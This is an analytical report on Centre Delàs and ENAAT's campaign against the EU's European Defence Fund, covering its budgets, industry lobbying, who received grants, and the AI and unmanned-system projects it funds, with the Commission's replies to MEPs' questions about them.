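# Centre Delàs and the European Defence Fund: the case against EU funding of military research

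## The centre, the EU's military research programmes and the objection of principle

Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau is a peace research centre in Barcelona that studies military spending, the arms trade and disarmament. It regularly criticises the European Defence Fund (the Fund), the programme of about €8 billion through which the EU pays for military research and development from 2021 to 2027. Before 2017 the EU had no programme for strictly military research. It then launched, in quick succession, a small research pilot, a larger pilot for developing equipment, and the Fund. Centre Delàs works on this with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a network of campaign groups to which it belongs. Their complaints now cover who designed the programmes, what the money buys and who checks it, but the first was that the EU should not pay for this kind of research at all.

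### The centre and its authors

The centre grew out of a campaign against the arms trade that started in 1988. It was created in 1999 inside the organisation Justícia i Pau (Justice and Peace) and has since become independent, according to IANSA's *Our members*, a directory of groups working on small arms. The International Peace Bureau's *Centre d Estudis per la Pau J M Delàs* traces the name to Josep Manuel Delàs, a former army reserve commander who chaired Justice and Peace in Girona and devoted his last years to non-violence. The same entry gives the centre's mission as a culture of peace and "the construction of a disarmed society". Because the centre campaigns as well as doing research, its figures need checking, as any campaigner's do.

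The centre's work has received public and charitable funding. The Generalitat, the regional government of Catalonia, supported its 2024 report on peace policy. The Network for Social Change Charitable Trust funded *Fanning the Flames*, a 2022 report that the Transnational Institute (TNI) published with ENAAT and the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel.

Pere Brunet is the centre's main author on the Fund. He contributed to the 2022 report, wrote the 2023 working paper with Teresa de Fortuny and Xavier Bohigas, and is sole author of the 2024 report. Joaquín Rodríguez Alvarez is one of the ten authors of the 2022 report, and Brunet credits him, along with Mark Akkerman and Laëtitia Sédou, with research for ENAAT's EU project on which the 2024 report rests. The centre's publications on EU military funding, alone or with partners, include:

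- a 2019 report on EU funding for the defence sector, one of three that the centre took to Brussels that December, as Statewatch's *Workshop on defence and security* (2019) records;
- the 2022 report, on the two pilot programmes;
- Brunet, de Fortuny and Bohigas's *Analysis of the first R&D projects of the European Defence Fund* (the 2023 working paper), on the 60 projects of the Fund's first call;
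- ENAAT's *From war lobby to war economy* (2023), on lobbying, by Akkerman and the centre's Chloé Meulewaeter;
- Brunet, Calvo and colleagues' *Peace and Disarmament in Europe* (2024), which sets out the centre's alternative to military security;
- Brunet's *The European Defence Fund* (2024) (the 2024 report), on what the Commission would and would not disclose about six projects;
- "Europe's arms build-up and the inefficiency of the war industry" (2026), the newest.

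### Two pilots and a fund

The first pilot, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR), had €90 million for research between 2017 and 2019. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states plan and buy equipment together, ran it on the Commission's behalf. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) followed in 2019 and 2020 with €500 million for developing equipment. The Fund covers both research and development, and the Commission manages it directly through the department for defence industry and space it set up in January 2020.

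| Programme | Years | Budget | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADR | 2017–2019 | €90 million | €30 million | Research |
| EDIDP | 2019–2020 | €500 million | €250 million | Development |
| The Fund | 2021–2027 | €8 billion | €1,143 million | Research (€2.7 billion) and development (€5.3 billion) |

Sebastian Clapp's *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing, gives the €8 billion total and its split between research and development. The European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026) puts the budget at €7.3 billion. The auditors count €1.5 billion of that as funding for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, a scheme that steers money from several EU programmes towards critical technologies. Clapp describes the same €1.5 billion as a later top-up that the EU set aside for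 a separate arms-production programme instead of extra Fund projects. Adding the top-up to €8 billion would give €9.5 billion, so it cannot explain the lower figure. Most likely, €8 billion was the Fund's initial budget and €7.3 billion is its budget after later transfers between programmes.

The headline figure of 1,250 per cent for the growth from the pilots to the Fund is arithmetically correct, since €8 billion is 13.6 times the pilots' combined €590 million. But it overstates the growth in annual funding, because the Fund runs for seven years and the pilots together ran for four. Annual funding still rose steeply, from an average of €147.5 million under the pilots to €1,143 million under the Fund, about 7.7 times as much (7.1 times on the auditors' lower total). Research funding grew fastest, from €30 million a year to about €386 million, nearly thirteenfold, while annual development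 funding roughly tripled.

### How a grant comes about

Each year the Commission works with a committee of member states and the European Defence Agency to draw up a work programme of topics it will fund, starting from a shared list of capabilities that national armed forces lack. A call for proposals follows. Applicants must form a consortium of at least three organisations from three different member states or Norway; Clapp gives the average as 19 organisations from eight countries. Outside experts then evaluate the proposals and their costs, and carry out ethics reviews. The European Ombudsman examined this process in her *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest*. Winners normally sign a grant agreement with the Commission, but it can also hand a project to another body. OCCAR, an intergovernmental organisation that manages joint arms programmes,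 is the granting authority for the European Patrol Corvette, a €60 million warship design project.

Brunet reports that 142 consortia applied in the first call and 60 won funding. The winners shared €1,166 million, of which €322 million went to research and €845 million to development.

The EU's share of the costs depends on how close the work is to a finished weapon. The EU can pay all the eligible costs of research. For development, the basic rate ranges from 20 to 80 per cent across the stages from prototype to certification, with bonuses for consortia that include smaller firms or that belong to PESCO, a framework in which member states commit themselves to joint military projects. National governments or the companies pay the rest, and Clapp describes long negotiations between governments over who pays and who may use the results.

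Centre Delàs and ENAAT draw two conclusions from this design, and both go somewhat too far. Brunet writes that member states "will have to purchase these results", so that the industry has guaranteed customers before it begins. Purchases are much less certain in Clapp's account. The Fund's success depends on governments choosing to buy, the Commission's own evaluation calls for more certainty about procurement, and four countries have confirmed an interest in the corvette, but only some have backed that interest with money. In *EDF 2021 projects fit ill with EU's founding principles and values*, its launch notice for the 2023 working paper, ENAAT also expects total spending to reach five times the EU's contribution. Co-financing alone gives a factor of five only where the EU pays 20 per cent, the lowest rate. At 80 per cent the factor is 1.25, and fully funded research needs no national money.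 Later purchases could push the total to five times or beyond, but that depends on what governments decide to buy.

### The objections of 2016

ENAAT's position paper of 30 August 2016, *Why the EU should not subsidy military research*, asked members of the European Parliament to remove €25 million for PADR from the 2017 budget. It warned that this was the first instalment of about €80 million over three years, which would be followed by a €3.5 billion research programme. The estimate for PADR was close. For the successor programme, ENAAT overestimated research funding but greatly underestimated the total, because it did not foresee the larger development budget.

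The objection of principle is about what the EU is for, so budget figures cannot settle it. ENAAT saw in the proposal "a worrying shift of the EU mission", away from keeping the peace by civilian means and towards military power. It argued that governments have promised for decades that more arms would bring peace through deterrence, but the result has been proliferation and instability. The EU, in its view, could try another model instead of becoming a "pale copy of the US". The EU treaties bar the common budget from financing operations with military or defence implications, as the European Court of Auditors explains, but they allow the EU to strengthen the arms industry as a matter of industrial policy, and the Fund rests on that second power. Wendela de Vries of Stop Wapenhandel, a co-author of Brunet's, uses this industrial basis as an argument against the Fund. She argues that if the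 Commission's industry department first shaped the policy, then it is driven by industrial interests, with security secondary.

ENAAT's second charge is that the money comes at the expense of social needs and peace work. The EU budget is a fixed sum over several years, so new tasks compete with old ones. The 2016 paper compares PADR with the EU's instrument for stability and peace, which had €25.5 million over four years for mediation, dialogue and reconciliation by local groups abroad. PADR was to receive almost the same amount in its first year alone. ENAAT added that spending on climate or peacebuilding would create at least as many jobs. Clapp, however, cites an estimate by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the Fund could add up to €2.95 billion to the EU's output in 2030 and some 32,000 jobs. That estimate does not show what the same money would have added if spent on hospitals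 or schools, which is the comparison ENAAT asked for. The Fund is nevertheless small relative to national military budgets, with a yearly average under 0.3 per cent of the €418 billion that member states spent on defence in 2025. The charge has force when the Fund is compared with other parts of the EU budget, but the Fund is too small to explain a lack of money for Europe's welfare states.

The argument that EU funding fuels an arms race began with exports. In 2016 ENAAT predicted that within 10 or 15 years companies would pass EU-funded technology to foreign customers to win contracts, and that Europe would then have to pay for the next generation. ENAAT's current campaign statement argues more broadly that the subsidies help European firms compete and export, which worsens a global arms race that feeds conflicts. The industry does defend public support partly as a way to promote exports,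 since national markets in Europe are small. But none of the Fund's own projects had finished by the time of the Commission's evaluation in June 2025, so the charge remains a prediction and nobody can yet trace an exported weapon to the Fund.

The rest of the 2016 paper is more practical, and later events bore out some of it. ENAAT complained that the EU was about to launch PADR before an even smaller trial project had signed its grants, leaving nothing to learn from. The same problem recurred when the Fund followed PADR. The European Court of Auditors published its audit of PADR in April 2023, two years into the Fund. Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says EU lacks a long-term strategy for its defence spending* (2023) reported that PADR had let the EU try out ways of funding defence research, but that delays and a lack of results limited the lessons for the far bigger programme that followed.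 Research Professional News's *Precursor to €8 billion European Defence Fund suffered delays* (2023) noted a further criticism, that the EU had planned too little for how anyone would use the research.

In the 2024 report, Brunet repeats the 2016 list almost point by point and finds that it applies to the Fund as it did to the pilots.

### Shared security, and the war in Ukraine

*Peace and Disarmament in Europe* sets out the centre's alternative. It distinguishes negative peace, the absence of war, from positive peace, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung's term for a condition in which the injustices that lead to violence are gone as well. On this view, rivals build security together. Tica Font compares deterrence to poker because each side must look stronger than it is and so keeps raising the stakes, which leaves the underlying dispute unresolved. She proposes détente, meaning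 an end to threats and a search for common interests. The paper's recommendations include a stronger EU diplomatic service, tighter limits on arms exports, the conversion of arms factories to civilian production and a security policy independent of NATO.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the obvious difficulty for the objection of principle. The paper holds Russia responsible, but also blames European governments and NATO's eastward expansion. It questions whether weak deterrence caused the war, since other weakly armed countries have powerful neighbours and have not been invaded. It also notes that NATO's European members spent about €367 billion on their militaries in 2023, compared with Russia's €100 billion or so.

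The argument about weakly armed countries is poor. Most of them live in peace, but that is weak evidence about the ones a neighbour wants to attack. Font doubts that Russia would attack the EU because it "would be suicide for everyone", which seems to describe deterrence. The authors also don't explain how détente would restrain a government that has already chosen war. The spending comparison is a better argument, even though the same money buys more in Russia. If Europe already outspends Russia by more than three to one, lack of money cannot be the only problem.

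Defenders of the Fund largely agree with that last point and build their case on it. They say Europe wastes money because 27 governments plan and buy separately. In 2021 only about 18 per cent of equipment purchases were joint. Two rival groups, each including EU members, are developing separate sixth-generation fighter aircraft. Clapp cites an estimate from the Parliament's researchers that closer cooperation could save between €18 billion and €57 billion a year. Europe also depends on suppliers outside the EU. From the invasion until June 2023, EU states placed 78 per cent of their arms purchases outside the EU, including 63 per cent in the United States. Euronews (2025) reported that the think tank Bruegel found Europe still highly vulnerable because of this dependence, especially for high-end equipment. The Fund addresses the waste directly because it pays only for cross-border projects,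 and several independent analysts whom Clapp cites want it enlarged.

ENAAT argued in 2016 that money would not change states' habits, because they had called for cooperation for decades while joint research projects fell by 40 per cent between 2006 and 2013, faster than research spending as a whole. ENAAT was too pessimistic about participation. By 2025 the Fund had brought 1,366 organisations from 26 member states and Norway into joint work, and it now finances about half of all collaborative defence research in the EU. It is less clear whether governments have begun to buy together. The European Defence Agency has not reported consistently on joint purchases since 2022, because states send it incomplete data, and the auditors still warn of fragmented investment and duplication.

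The war in Ukraine supports the case for the Fund less directly than its defenders suggest. The EU had launched both pilots and the Fund before February 2022, so the invasion can justify expanding the policy but did not prompt it. The most urgent problem the war exposed was low ammunition production. In 2022 European factories were making 300,000 to 400,000 heavy artillery shells a year, roughly what Ukraine fired in two months. The EU responded with a separate ammunition programme, while the Fund pays for equipment that armies may receive in the 2030s.

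### From the 2025 call to the next budget

The Fund has kept growing. In its 2025 call the Commission selected 57 projects to receive €1.07 billion, bringing the total since 2021 to 281 projects. For 2028 to 2034 it has proposed merging several defence programmes into a European Competitiveness Fund of €234 billion. About €125 billion of that would go to resilience and security, the defence industry and space; Clapp gives €131 billion for defence, security and space, five times the current level. Neither figure is directly comparable with the European Defence Fund's €8 billion, because both include satellites and civil security as well as arms. The proposal still needed approval when the auditors finished their review in July 2026.

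ENAAT has moved its campaign to this larger target. On 17 June 2026, the day before EU leaders met to discuss the next budget, it joined the Transnational Institute and the Stop ReArm Europe campaign in an open letter, "Security for Whom?", which ENAAT summarises as a call to reject the military increase and invest in human security. Its July newsletter included two factsheets, one on EU military spending until 2027 and one on the 2028–2034 proposal. The first is subtitled "From 'Peace Project' to Arms Investor", which restates the objection of 2016. Centre Delàs's newest report also criticises the industry's efficiency. The centre and ENAAT called a workshop on that theme at the European Parliament for 1 December 2026, hosted by the Belgian left-wing MEP Marc Botenga.

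## The arms industry's part in designing the programmes and its share of the money

Separately from their objection in principle to EU funding of military research, Centre Delàs and ENAAT argue that the arms industry asked for the programmes, helped to write the proposal and then took a large part of the grants. There is decent evidence for each of these claims, but their conclusion that the lobbying caused the grants is much harder to establish.

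### From a request to a proposal

In the first chapter of TNI's 2022 report, Mark Akkerman starts his account in 2010, when the industry's main lobby, the AeroSpace and Defence Industries Association of Europe (ASD), called for significant EU funding for research. In 2015 the Commission set up the Group of Personalities to advise it on defence research. Nine of the panel's 16 members came from arms companies (Airbus, BAE Systems, Indra, Leonardo, MBDA and Saab), institutes that do military research (Fraunhofer in Germany and TNO in the Netherlands) and ASD, with one member from each. The members included the chief executives of Leonardo, Airbus and Saab, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Analysis of the first R&D projects of the European Defence Fund*, a summary of the 2023 working paper. In February 2016 the Group recommended spending billions of euros on military research and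 development. The Commission announced its plan for the Fund that November.

Fraunhofer's president held its seat, but Akkerman reports that Klaus Thoma, a former chair of Fraunhofer's defence and security group, did much of the work. During the same period, the European Parliament hired Thoma as an independent expert to study whether the EU needed a defence research programme. Members friendly to the industry then used his study to persuade colleagues to approve PADR. This is the most troubling episode in the chapter, because the Parliament needed an independent check on views that Thoma had helped to form.

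Akkerman and his co-authors also write that the Commission copied terminology from the Group's report word for word. Brunet traces the industry's wording further, into the calls for proposals, the applications and the public descriptions of projects. The passages that Akkerman quotes from both documents, on the industry's need for export markets, make the same argument but have almost no phrases in common. Because the Commission had appointed the Group to give it material for a proposal, even exact copying would prove little, and critics have a stronger case against the Commission's choice of members.

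The industry also won favourable terms. Akkerman writes that EU-funded research normally brings joint ownership with the EU and open access to results, whereas members of a defence consortium keep sole ownership. This is wrong about ownership, because participants in Horizon 2020, the EU's civil research programme at the time, also owned their results. The loss of open access is a real difference, though a military programme could hardly publish everything. Akkerman's complaint about the pilots' advisers is stronger. The Commission created no formal advisory group, whose members and meetings would have been listed in a public register, so campaigners had to file freedom-of-information requests to learn about the Commission's contacts with companies.

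In 2019 the Parliament's industry committee approved a provisional deal with national governments on the Fund. ENAAT warned in *EU Defence Fund provisional agreement sets dangerous precedent against democratic functioning* that the deal would damage the Parliament's oversight. The warning has some support, since the Parliament has no seat on the committee of member states that votes on the Fund's yearly work programmes.

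Governments approve the Fund's topics through that committee, which also counts against the view that companies run the Fund. But some of those governments own shares in arms companies. In 2022 Italy owned 30.2 per cent of Leonardo, France 25.7 per cent of Thales and Spain 18.7 per cent of Indra. A government with a stake in a company likely to win funding has its own reason to favour a topic, regardless of lobbying. The industry also did not get everything it wanted. ASD was unenthusiastic about special provisions for smaller firms, which the Fund now has, and negotiations cut the Commission's proposed budget from €13 billion to €8 billion.

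### Who received the money

According to the 2022 report's central figure, organisations in the Group received over €86 million from the pilots, or 30.7 per cent. That percentage is a share of the €280.92 million in the 29 projects, out of 62, for which the Commission had published each participant's share, though the summary presents it as a share of the allocated budget. Against the full €576.5 million in grants, €86 million is 15 per cent. The true share must be higher, because Airbus and Leonardo also belong to the consortium for a European drone, the largest project at €98.1 million, which is outside the 29.

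On the same partial base, the 15 largest recipients received more than 59 per cent of the money, and organisations in France, Italy, Germany and Spain received 68.4 per cent. In a later ENAAT count, which Brunet reprints, the shares are lower, at about 51 per cent for the 15 largest recipients and 65.1 per cent for the four countries.

Brunet reports that Leonardo, Thales, Airbus, Saab and Indra received over 30 per cent of the money awarded in the Fund's 2021 call. *Europe’s military programmes* (D’Aprile, Koehler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French think tank, for the 2021 and 2022 calls together. In those figures, the same five companies received €468 million, about 23 per cent of the roughly €2 billion awarded. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because both can be right only if the companies' share fell to 14 per cent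 or less in 2022. Different ways of counting subsidiaries and joint ventures may explain part of the discrepancy.

### Whether lobbying explains the grants

The introduction to the 2022 report asserts a "direct causal relationship" between increased lobbying in Brussels and later funding for arms companies. Akkerman's profiles of the largest recipients contain the data for a rough test of this claim, although the chapter does not attempt one. The table combines those data with the think tank's figures for the Fund.

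| Company | In the Group | Arms sales, 2020 | Brussels lobby budget, 2020 | Meetings with the Commission | Pilot grants (29 projects) | Fund grants, 2021–2022 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Yes | $11.2bn | €0.3–0.4m | 47 | €28.7m | €125m |
| Indra | Yes | $0.6bn | €0.9–1.0m | 17 | €22.8m | €63m |
| Safran | No | $4.7bn | €0.3–0.4m | 15 | €22.3m | €27m |
| Thales | No | $9.2bn | €0.3–0.4m | 28 | €18.6m | €125m |
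| Airbus | Yes | $12.0bn | €1.25–1.5m | 222 | €10.2m | €97m |
| Saab | Yes | $3.4bn | €0.2–0.3m (2018) | 16 | €10.1m | €58m |
| Hensoldt | No | $1.4bn | €0.5–0.6m | 3 | €8.1m | €30m |

The four companies from the Group had 64 per cent of the seven companies' combined arms sales. They received 59 per cent of the seven's pilot grants and 65 per cent of the seven's grants from the Fund, so membership brought no visible advantage over other large firms once size is taken into account. Lobbying effort is also a poor guide to who received grants. Airbus had the largest lobby budget and by far the most meetings, yet it received less than half as much from these pilot projects as Safran, though Airbus also lobbies on civil aircraft and the count leaves out its drone money. Indra stands out because it had 1.4 per cent of the arms sales but 19 per cent of the pilot grants and the second-largest lobby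 budget. Its arms sales understate its capabilities, since it is an IT and consultancy company, but its grants are still the best place to look for evidence of favouritism.

This evidence bears only on whether seats in the Group steered grants to their holders. Critics can still make the broader claim that lobbying created the Fund and all the big firms gained, whether or not they were members. In support of this, ASD represented the whole industry, which made its request six years before the Commission proposed anything. But there were other pressures in those years. D'Aprile and colleagues mention Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2014 and the election of Donald Trump in 2016, which raised doubts about American protection. Csernatoni, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asks which historical, institutional and strategic forces made the EU's and industry's activism possible,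 and anyone claiming that lobbying created the Fund has to account for those forces. The evidence makes it likely that the industry influenced the Fund's design, but doesn't show that there would have been no Fund without the lobbying.

Large firms also had ordinary reasons to win, since they already had the engineers and the partners. A study for the European Parliament, which Akkerman cites, found that the pilots' short deadlines made it almost impossible for newcomers to join a consortium unless they already had ties to others in it. Under EDIDP the Commission awarded €137 million of the €500 million directly, without competition, including the grant for the drone. The most useful comparison would be between each company's share of the grants and its share of Europe's whole arms industry, ideally alongside the success rates of members' and non-members' bids. If members won more often with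 proposals of equal quality, the charge of favouritism would be much stronger.

### Bribery cases and arms exports

Andrew Feinstein and Alix Smidman, who wrote the second chapter of the 2022 report, find substantial corruption allegations against five of the eight largest recipients: Airbus, Leonardo, Saab, Safran and Thales. These five had received €89.9 million from the pilots. The International Peace Bureau's summary gives all five "lengthy histories of corruption, misconduct and irregularities", but the cases vary a great deal:

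- Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay nearly €3.7 billion to settle bribery charges in France, the UK and the US. In 2021 its subsidiary GPT pleaded guilty to corruption over a Saudi contract.
- Leonardo's helicopter subsidiary reached a settlement in Milan over a sale to India, but Italy's supreme court acquitted two senior executives in 2019. A prosecution in India was still open in 2022.
- Thales was a co-accused in a South African trial over a 1999 arms deal, also unfinished in 2022.
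- Safran won its appeal in 2015 against a conviction for bribing Nigerian officials.
- Saab faced allegations over fighter sales that it made jointly with BAE Systems. Feinstein and Smidman cite no conviction of Saab.

A guilty plea or a multi-billion settlement is a fair reason to ask why a company still qualifies for public money, and the Commission excluded nobody from the 2021 call. An overturned conviction is a much weaker reason. Feinstein and Smidman reply that prosecutors rarely win such cases because secrecy and chains of intermediaries hide the payments. They may well be right, but an acquittal is still not evidence of guilt.

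The charge about exports is better supported. For 2016 to 2021, Akkerman lists controversial export destinations for all seven companies in the table, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Airbus and Leonardo help build the Eurofighter jets that Saudi Arabia flew in the war in Yemen, and Thales supplied targeting devices for them. Brunet repeats the charge in 2024 but cites only a private communication from Akkerman, so the 2022 chapter remains the source to check. These exports do not involve weapons developed with the Fund's money, and national governments, which license arms exports, share the responsibility.

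### Five times the money, and guaranteed buyers

ENAAT forecasts total spending of five times the EU's contribution, which national co-financing alone would not reach. Even if the EU had paid only the lowest basic rate for every development project in the 2021 call, total spending would have been about €4.5 billion, or 3.9 times the grants. At the highest basic rate, it would have been 1.2 times the grants. The rest of the forecast spending has to come from governments buying the products.

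Regulation (EU) 2021/697, the law that set up the Fund, does not require states to buy the resulting products, although Brunet claims that the Fund's rules do. For prototypes and later stages of development, a consortium must show that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way. Akkerman gets this right in the 2022 report, quoting a passage that refers only to "the intention of Member States" to acquire the result together. Finabel (2024), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, says the EU dropped the procurement part of the original plan when the Fund began in 2021.

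According to the Commission's summary report of June 2025, half of the member states consulted were already buying results from the Fund or its pilots, or expected to do so soon, while the others thought it too early to tell. The Dutch and Belgian navies have ordered 12 minehunting ships that carry technology from EU-supported projects. Co-financing is less secure than ENAAT's forecast implies. Applicants must show where the rest of the money will come from, yet some projects still lacked it several years after they began.

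### The Commission's reply and the independent data

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) describes a much more open programme than the critics do. Projects from the first three calls include 598 small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The projects brought in 275 participants in 2022 and 286 in 2023 that had never worked in the Fund or its pilots. In each of 15 member states, local organisations received about as much or more from the Fund in its first year as their government spent on defence research and development.

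SMEs make up 43 per cent of participants but receive around 20 per cent of the funding, €577 million in all, or just under €1 million each. Thales alone received €125 million in two calls. D'Aprile and colleagues, who are critical of the Fund, put the SME share of funding at 18 per cent in 2021, 20 per cent in 2022 and 18 per cent in 2023. It is hard to say whether 20 per cent is a good result, because the EU set neither a baseline nor a target for the Fund's indicators. The evaluation's strongest praise comes largely from interested parties. The evaluation relies heavily on consultations with participants and on a position paper from an expert group of about 60 members, set up in 2021, that includes defence companies as well as research bodies and NGOs.

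Fiott (2026), an analyst at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who wants a larger Fund, counted participation over all five calls from 2021 to 2025. Thales leads with 105 participations, followed by Leonardo with 75 and Indra with 68. Fraunhofer and TNO, the two institutes from the Group, are also in the top six. Organisations from France, Italy, Germany and Spain lead 171 of the 282 projects, or 61 per cent, compared with 68 per cent under the pilots. Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Estonia, Luxembourg, Poland and Romania have increased their participation year on year. These counts do not show how the money was divided, since a minor partner counts as much as a project leader. Fiott's total of 3,171 "unique entities" is too high because it adds up yearly figures, counting returning participants more than once.

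An earlier brief, Fiott (2025), found that projects with fewer than ten participants rose from 24 in 2021 to 38 in 2024, while those with 30 or more fell from five to three. Small projects give newcomers a way to take part, but big weapons programmes absorb more of the budget. In *The Governance of the European Defence Fund*, Brichet, Chouarbi and colleagues (2021) anticipated a choice between ambitious projects led by the four big industrial states and a larger number of modest ones open to more countries. The 2026 call, worth about €1 billion, offers support for smaller firms but also seeks bids for four projects that few European companies could lead: a missile interceptor, a main battle tank, a multiple rocket launcher and a semi-autonomous vessel.

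## What the money pays for: AI, unmanned systems and new weapons

Brunet's studies of the technology funded by the EU's military grants rely mostly on short public descriptions of the projects. He is mainly concerned about AI in unmanned vehicles and weapons, which the Fund's rules restrict but do not ban.

### Counting technologies in the pilots

For his chapter in TNI's 2022 report, Brunet drew 36 keywords from the text of EDIDP's 2019 call and from the online descriptions of projects. They include "unmanned systems", "target location" and "artificial intelligence". He applied them to 34 projects, all 18 from PADR and the 16 from EDIDP's first round, and then sorted the projects by whether the technology serves protection, combat or both, and by whether it is disruptive, meaning that it could radically change how wars are fought. He found that:

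- 12 projects develop or use unmanned systems;
- six use AI, 23 do not, and five are unclear;
- 22 develop disruptive tools that could serve in defence or attack;
- three develop disruptive combat systems.

The three combat systems are PILUM, TALOS and LynkEUs. PILUM studies a railgun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force instead of a chemical propellant, and plans a full-scale demonstrator by 2028. TALOS works on parts of a high-power laser weapon, which might shoot down drones. LynkEUs links a ground-launched missile to a drone that finds and marks targets beyond the crew's line of sight.

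None of these three is among the six AI projects or the five unclear ones. Brunet also writes that the AI in the listed projects is not related to attack functions, so by his count the pilots he studied did not include AI that picks targets for a weapon. He is still worried, because more than a third of the projects build basic tools for forecasting, command or integration, and he expects later projects to adapt such tools for more specific military purposes.

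"Disruptive" is a loose label for the 22 projects, which include a flight-training simulator, adaptive camouflage and a satellite navigation receiver. The Fund's regulation reserves the word for technology that brings radical change, for instance by making existing equipment obsolete. In the 2024 call, only nine of 62 projects aimed at disruptive technology, with a dedicated €45 million out of €910 million, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps*. The chapter also gives 25 as the number of projects whose technology could serve in both defence and combat, but the correct figure is 23 because two projects are counted twice.

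The count of six AI projects depends more on judgement than the keyword method suggests. Only five projects have the AI keyword, and Brunet leaves out one of them, the drone-swarm simulation DRONEDGE-E, explaining in a note that its description is incoherent and that it is only a simulation study. The count also includes AIDED and iMUGS, which don't have the keyword. AIDED and another swarm project, ARTUS, have the same four keywords, but Brunet puts AIDED under AI and ARTUS under "unclear".

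Brunet also had little evidence to work from. In August 2021 he searched online for public material about each project. He found none for five of the six AI projects, and only press releases for the sixth, LOTUS. His descriptions of them come from the EU's brief summaries, which state the projects' aims but not their designs. The sample also leaves out 28 of the 62 pilot projects, including the largest, the European drone. The figures of 12 and six are therefore a rough guide to the first rounds, and the pilots as a whole certainly included more unmanned technology.

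### AIDED, iMUGS and LOTUS

Brunet singles out these three projects as controversial because they combine unmanned systems with AI. They raise quite different problems.

AIDED uses a swarm of ground robots to find mines and other explosives, map them and propose a safe route. The swarm is also meant to carry wounded soldiers. A mistake could kill someone who trusts the route, but the robots don't attack anyone, and the obvious alternative is to send a person with a detector. The project seems out of place on a list of the most worrying ones, unless the fear is that someone will reuse the swarm software in a weapon.

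iMUGS designs a common architecture for manned and unmanned systems on the ground and in the air, with tests on an existing ground vehicle. Here the worry is easier to understand. The same vehicle can carry stretchers, sensors or a machine gun, so the risk depends on the payload and on how much the operator leaves to the software.

LOTUS is a surveillance aircraft that radar cannot easily detect. A "mother" drone launches smaller ones with folding wings, and the stated purpose is to watch borders and migration flows. The immediate concern is the privacy and rights of migrants, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not protect.

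Brunet separately objects to armed drones that people fly remotely, citing writers who argue that killing from a distant screen lowers the threshold for violence and hides responsibility. But artillery crews also kill from a distance and rarely see their targets, while a drone operator may watch one for hours. The objection is stronger for swarms. Brunet cites the researcher Maaike Verbruggen, who warns that controlling a swarm can weaken operators' sense of moral responsibility, and that they may still be unfairly blamed for a system too demanding for one person to follow.

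He concedes that the information is too vague for a final judgement on any of these projects.

### The first call, and a sample of six projects

The 2023 working paper moved from the pilots to the Fund's first call and describes 14 of the call's 60 projects in detail. According to the International Peace Bureau's summary, the paper concludes that every project it analysed fits poorly with the EU's founding values, and that those using deep learning are more worrying still. Deep learning is the method behind most current AI, in which a large neural network learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The first conclusion restates the objection of principle and can't help anyone choose between projects. The conclusion about deep learning is more specific, and in its launch notice ENAAT bases it on AI's proneness to error, the difficulty of explaining its decisions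 and the lack of proper oversight.

Brunet narrowed the field further in 2024 to six projects, each with more than €40 million from the EU:

- EPC, the European Patrol Corvette;
- FAMOUS2, armoured vehicles;
- EPIIC, cockpit systems for fighter pilots;
- EICACS, common standards for manned and unmanned aircraft that fight together;
- COUNTERACT, medicines against chemical, biological and radiation threats;
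- EuroHAPS, high-altitude airships and balloons for surveillance.

Together they received €396.7 million, or 34 per cent of the money awarded in the call. The report's executive summary says "nearly half", which is wrong.

The six projects that Brunet calls a representative sample average €66 million each, compared with €14 million for the other 54. They come from five subject areas, while the Spanish magazine Atalayar counts 15 in the call. None comes from space, cyber defence or the area the Fund labels disruptive technologies. The sample also omits COMMANDS, a €24.8 million project on cooperating manned and unmanned ground systems, and EU HYDEF, an interceptor against very fast missiles with a larger grant than any of the six.

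The sample covers the big combat programmes much better. EPC, FAMOUS2, EPIIC and EICACS account for 68 per cent of the money for air, land and naval combat, based on Atalayar's totals. The six sampled projects are a sensible choice for examining how openly the Commission discusses its most expensive projects, but they cannot show how common AI is across all 60. Brunet writes that a significant number of projects mention AI and that most of the others will probably use it in some subsystem. The second claim is a reasonable guess. The European Commission's *European Defence Fund 2021 Calls for Proposals* (2022) lists AI among the critical technologies to receive support.

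### What MEPs asked and what the Commission answered

In December 2023 Marc Botenga put written questions to the Commission about the six projects. Özlem Demirel, a fellow MEP from the Left group, joined him on four of them. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, answered on 5 April 2024. Brunet's report reprints the exchange.

| Project | EU grant | Question about AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
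| EPC | €60.0m | Will the finished ships use AI, and for what? | The project will consider AI for ship control systems and threat assessment |
| FAMOUS2 | €94.8m | Which uses of AI are planned for the vehicles and tanks? | It will consider AI for vehicle control systems and threat assessment |
| EPIIC | €75.0m | Which tasks will be automatic, and which AI will assist the pilot? | Pilots always supervise the aircraft under their responsibility; no list of tasks or technologies |
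| EICACS | €74.8m | What are five technical requirements for on-board AI, and the rules for certifying it? | The project is developing guidance on validating AI; no requirements listed |
| COUNTERACT | €49.1m | None | No mention of AI |
| EuroHAPS | €43.0m | Will AI classify targets, how often will it fail, and can it tell military from civilian? | No AI or machine learning planned |

Brunet calls the answers vague and thinks they reflect an interest in hiding the projects' real aims. That criticism is unfair for some of the answers. The reply on EuroHAPS was very clear, and the Commission also stated that FAMOUS2 will not design, build or test new unmanned armoured vehicles. EPC was in the study and initial design stage, so "will consider options" may have been accurate.

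The replies on EPIIC and EICACS are much worse. On EPIIC, the MEPs asked which tasks a fighter's computer would perform by itself and were told that pilots "always supervise". Supervision can mean approving each attack or watching a machine that will carry on unless someone stops it, and this difference is the main issue in the debate on autonomous weapons. On EICACS, Botenga asked for requirements already defined in the project and got none. Both replies left MEPs unable to judge the projects, though neither proves concealment.

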